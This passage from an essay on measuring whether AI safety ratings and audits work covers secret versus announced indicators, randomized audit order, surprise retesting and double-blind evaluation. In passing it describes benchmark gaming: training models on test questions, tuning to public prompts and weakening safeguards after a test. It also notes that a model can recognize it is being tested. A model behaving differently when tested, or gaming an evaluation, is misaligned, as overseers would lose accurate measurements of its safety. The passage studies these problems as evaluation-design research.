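The raters have to gather all the evidence themselves. A company can report only on indicators it knows about, so using its report would raise its scores on the announced indicators even if its behavior stayed the same. Gathering the evidence is a lot of work, but software can do some of it. For the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues searched for evidence on six companies and had an AI agent do the same. For the average company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on 8. People still had to check whether the agent's findings were relevant.

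The table gives invented results for five developers. Each figure is the number of indicators met, out of 20.

| Developer | Announced, before and after | Secret, before and after | Extra improvement on announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 16 | 12, 13 | 3 |
| B | 10, 15 | 10, 12 | 3 |
| C | 8, 14 | 9, 11 | 4 |
| D | 6, 9 | 6, 6 | 3 |
| E | 4, 6 | 3, 3 | 2 |
| Total out of 100 | 40, 60 | 40, 45 | 15 |

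Scores rose by 20 points on the announced indicators and by 5 on the secret ones. Selection can't explain the 15-point difference, because the comparison is within each developer. A new law or a better generation of models is also unlikely to explain it, since a coin flip decided which indicator in each pair would be public.

Luck is easier to rule out than before, because 20 coin tosses can produce 1,048,576 different lists. Suppose the announced indicator improved at more developers in 12 pairs, the secret one did in 3, and 5 pairs tied. If announcing made no difference, each indicator in the 15 untied pairs was equally likely to be the one that improved at more developers. Fifteen coin tosses produce 12 or more heads only 1.8 percent of the time (p = 0.018).

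The rater can conclude that announcing an indicator made it improve more than keeping it secret did. That is not the same as the effect of the whole rating, because the rating may also have changed the secret indicators. All three of these histories fit the results:

| Rise on both lists if nobody had announced anything | Effect on announced indicators | Effect on secret indicators | Average effect on all 40 |
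|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +15 | 0 | +7.5 |
| 0 | +20 | +5 | +12.5 |
| 10 | +10 | −5 | +2.5 |

In the second row, work on the announced indicators also helped with the secret ones. In the third, developers neglected whatever they didn't expect the rater to check. The rater could tell these explanations apart by scoring both lists for a year or two before announcing anything. If scores on both lists had already been rising by 5 points a year, the first row would be the most plausible.

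The difference of 15 doesn't prove anyone became safer, either. A developer may have published a policy that its staff ignore, or trained its model on the test questions. New questions can detect some of this for indicators based on tests. If a model's score on an announced topic rises by 20 points on published prompts but only 12 on new prompts of the same kind, about 8 points of the gain are score-only improvement.

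Developers may object that grading them on secret criteria is unfair. The rater could leave the secret indicators out of the published grades and release those indicators when the study ends. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a similar compromise for tests. The tester would keep the questions private but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so, as the College Board does for the SAT.

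A secret list may also change what developers do. Truong and colleagues describe a 2018 economic model by Ederer and colleagues in which people who don't know how much each measure will count spread their effort more widely. If developers did the same, it would be good for safety but would shrink the difference the study is meant to detect.

### Who already hides half the test

No AI rating body seems to have chosen at random which indicators to announce, but several testers do split their questions. The benchmark AILuminate has practice prompts for developers and hidden ones for the official test (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). MLCommons, the consortium that runs it, lists 12,000 prompts of each kind per language. MLCommons also offers an online practice test with a random subset of about half of the full prompt set, according to its *Technical Users*.

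MLCommons could run an experiment by comparing each system's official results on the practice prompts with its results on the rest. Because the split is random, a large gap would suggest that the developer had tuned the system to the practice prompts. But the comparison couldn't show whether developers neglect hazards outside the test, because both halves cover the same 12 kinds of hazard. A rater would have to hide whole topics from developers to find that out.

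*MCP-Atlas* (2026) compares models' scores on 500 public and 500 private tasks that test how well AI agents use software tools. Of the 20 models, 19 did better on the public tasks, by up to 9.6 percentage points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. The paper presents the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof that anyone trained on the public tasks, which may have been easier. Results from before the tasks became public, for the same models or older ones, would help settle this.

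Even secret questions can leak if the test runs on the developer's servers. In August 2026, Google announced a way to prevent this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes testing a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment, where Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The partners included MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. This method makes secret indicators much more practical, but it doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test, and the pilot covered only one small model on Google's own cloud.

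### Audits in random order

Regulators who plan to audit every developer can still draw lots for the order. Suppose they audit nine developers in groups of three, in January, May and September. Every four months, an outside tester measures the failure rates of all nine with the same kind of test. Regulators can then compare the first three developers with the six still waiting from January to May, and the first six with the last three from May to September. There are 1,680 ways to divide nine developers into three ordered groups of three, so having few developers is less of a problem than with a single draw.

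The design assumes that developers waiting for an audit behave as if none were coming. The study will understate the effect if they start preparing early and overstate it if they put off repairs until the auditor arrives. Telling each developer its audit date only a few weeks ahead would reduce both problems.

A small agency can't audit every developer at once, and choosing the order by lottery is at least as fair as going alphabetically. A dangerous developer might wait eight months for its audit, so if there is specific evidence of danger at one developer, the regulator should audit it immediately and leave it out of the lottery.

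### Testing again when nobody expects it

Jin and Vasserman learned most from what happened after drivers returned the device. An AI rater would similarly announce when a rating period ends, then repeat the tests unannounced a few months later, using new prompts of the same difficulty. The rater would compare the change in the failure rate on the rated topics with the change over the same months on topics the rating never covered. If performance falls only on the rated topics, the rating was probably keeping it higher.

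A driver can start braking late again the day the monitoring device comes out, but a released model's weights stay the same until the developer replaces them. The developer can still weaken the safeguards around the model, such as its filters, its hidden instructions and the staff who watch for misuse. The repeat test therefore has to use the product that customers use, and then the next model.

The design assumes that no unrelated update affected the rated topics more than the others. Like the original design, it would fail to detect any lasting improvement.

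Secret testing is difficult in practice. MLCommons (2026) warns that sending thousands of harmful prompts through an ordinary account would set off providers' abuse detection. It therefore tests through channels arranged with the providers, which means they know who is testing them. Developers could instead agree in advance to tests at unknown times from unknown accounts, or a law could require them to allow such tests. Small samples would attract less attention but would be imprecise. With 200 prompts and a failure rate of 10 percent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way.

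Such tests could help enforce an existing AILuminate rule. Ghosh and colleagues write that developers who advertise a result must keep the system's weights, instructions and safety features as they were in the test. MLCommons can check this by technical means or ask for periodic declarations, and a violation can lead to a permanent ban.

### Raising the reward after developers have joined

The South African lender surprised some borrowers with a better deal after they had accepted a loan. An insurer could do the same with businesses that use AI agents. It would offer 400 customers a 5 percent discount for good results in a safety assessment, wait for them to enroll, and then double the discount for a randomly chosen half. A year later it would compare the two halves on harm that the assessment doesn't measure, such as confirmed data leaks. Because both halves accepted the same offer, any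 difference too large to be chance comes from the larger discount.

As with the loans, the increase has to come as a surprise. The design fits ordinary businesses much better than leading developers, because there are too few leading developers and an affordable bonus would be trivial to them. To adapt it, a rater could wait until developers had enrolled and then double the weight of randomly chosen indicators, which would test how they respond to points rather than money.

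The result would show the effect of a larger reward, not of the whole scheme. The test also works only if harm is fairly common, since 200 customers in each half would be too few to detect a change in rare accidents.

### Volunteers and latecomers

If a law makes a voluntary rating scheme compulsory, researchers can learn about developers who would never have joined. To do so, they need to measure every developer's failure rate before the scheme starts, record who volunteers, and keep measuring volunteers and non-volunteers until after the law takes effect.

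In an invented example, volunteers had 10 failures per 1,000 tasks before joining and 7 afterward. The other developers stayed at 16 until the law required them to join, then fell to 15. Just before the law, the gap between the groups was 9. If nothing else was changing, selection accounted for 6 of that gap and the incentive for 3. A regulator who expected the reluctant developers to improve as much as the volunteers would have predicted a drop of 3, three times the actual drop.

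The comparison assumes that both groups faced the same scheme, but a law usually brings fines that the voluntary version didn't have. Reluctant developers may also start improving as soon as the law looks likely to pass. Another limitation is that nobody assigned the groups at random. The three federal bills are not yet law, so there is still time to take the first measurements.

### When one developer's audit affects another

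All the comparisons between developers assume that auditing one doesn't change how the others behave. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. It is very likely in AI because developers read each other's research and hire each other's staff. Ratings also work partly by comparison. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes its Index as a way to create reputational pressure by making companies' safety practices visible and comparable, so a better grade for one company is meant to put pressure on its rivals.

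Suppose audits prevent 10 failures at each audited developer, and competitors copy the fixes and prevent 6 each. Comparing the two groups would show a benefit of only 4 failures prevented per audited developer, although everyone became safer. Now suppose instead that competitors rush out new models while the audited developers are busy with repairs, and have 3 more failures each than they otherwise would. The comparison would then show a benefit of 13, although the audits prevented only 10. The second case is realistic because leading developers have made some of their safety promises conditional on what competitors do.

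A permutation test can still correctly reject the hypothesis that the audits affected nobody, but interference distorts the estimated size of the effect. Comparing each developer's results on announced and secret indicators avoids some of this problem, though copying can happen there too. A rater could measure the copying by confidentially announcing different indicators to different developers. If developer B improves more on indicators announced only to developer A than on those announced to nobody, B is probably copying A.

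### Keeping up with new models

Leading developers release new models every few months, so the model tested in the first round of a study will often be gone by the second. Researchers therefore have to track developers rather than individual models. They also need to know which changes in the results came from the product and which came from the test.

Tests lose their value quickly. MLCommons cites an assessment of 26 AI benchmarks that scored how well each would hold up over time. The median was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate got 75. MLCommons plans to replace prompts when they stop distinguishing between systems, and to track each prompt's difficulty with statistical methods used for exams such as the SAT.

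Replacing prompts makes scores hard to compare unless the old and new versions overlap. In this invented example, a tester runs both models on both sets:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 70 |
| New model | 88 | 79 |

The new model scores 8 or 9 points higher than the old one on either set of prompts, but a tester who ran only the old model on the old prompts and the new model on the new ones would report a fall from 80 to 79. Comparing the two models on the same prompts requires access to the old model, so developers should keep retired models available to raters for at least one more round.

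A company's rating can change without a new model. In the first two editions of the Transparency Index, Bommasani and colleagues rated three developers on the same model both times and five on a new model the second time. Both groups gained an average of 19 points, rounded to the nearest point.

### Who can go without an audit

For most AI ratings and audits, nobody knows whether they prevent serious harm, and a scheme that only looks reassuring could cause harm itself. This uncertainty makes it ethically reasonable to withhold a rating or audit from some developers in an experiment, as long as they keep all their existing safeguards and legal duties. It would be wrong to withhold an audit already known to prevent serious harm.

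The law also limits what regulators can randomize. The European Commission can't exempt a random half of developers from the AI Act. It probably has more freedom to choose which companies to inspect first or whose test results to recheck, and it should consider making those choices at random. California's workplace safety agency has already picked some of its inspections that way. A private rater has more freedom than a regulator because no developer is entitled to a rating.

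Researchers also need a rule for emergencies. If a tester discovers that a model in the comparison group will help with a chemical attack, the tester must tell the developer immediately, even though the repair will make the comparison group look safer. Researchers should still count that developer in its original group, because moving it would reintroduce selection bias.

### What every scorecard should publish

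Even a rater who never runs an experiment can make it possible for others to study the results. The minimum is:

- Results for a fixed panel of companies, next to the overall average. The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in its 2026 Index for one more edition, although DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose the companies. If DeepSeek leaves and nothing else changes, the average score will rise from 1.27 to 1.38.
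- A separate score for a core of frozen indicators, with the same wording and the same pass mark every time. The institute kept 35 of its indicators, which makes this easy. The Transparency Index kept only 9 in 2025.
- The name of every company that refused to take part. The institute lists the four that didn't answer its survey. Wan and colleagues name nine of the ten companies that they contacted but did not score, and give some of the reasons for refusing without attributing them.
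- The exact model versions and settings, and who chose them. In 2024 companies picked their own models for the Transparency Index, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that a company could choose its most transparent one. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* treats any change that affects how a system works as a new system. NIST, the American standards agency, suggests that evaluators who can't release full transcripts publish the configurations they used.

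When a panel of experts assigns the grades, the rater should also publish the average grade from the reviewers who served in both editions. Six of the seven reviewers on the 2026 Index had served in both, and their average would show whether the new reviewer contributed to the fall in xAI's grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but an average of six would reveal very little about any one of them.
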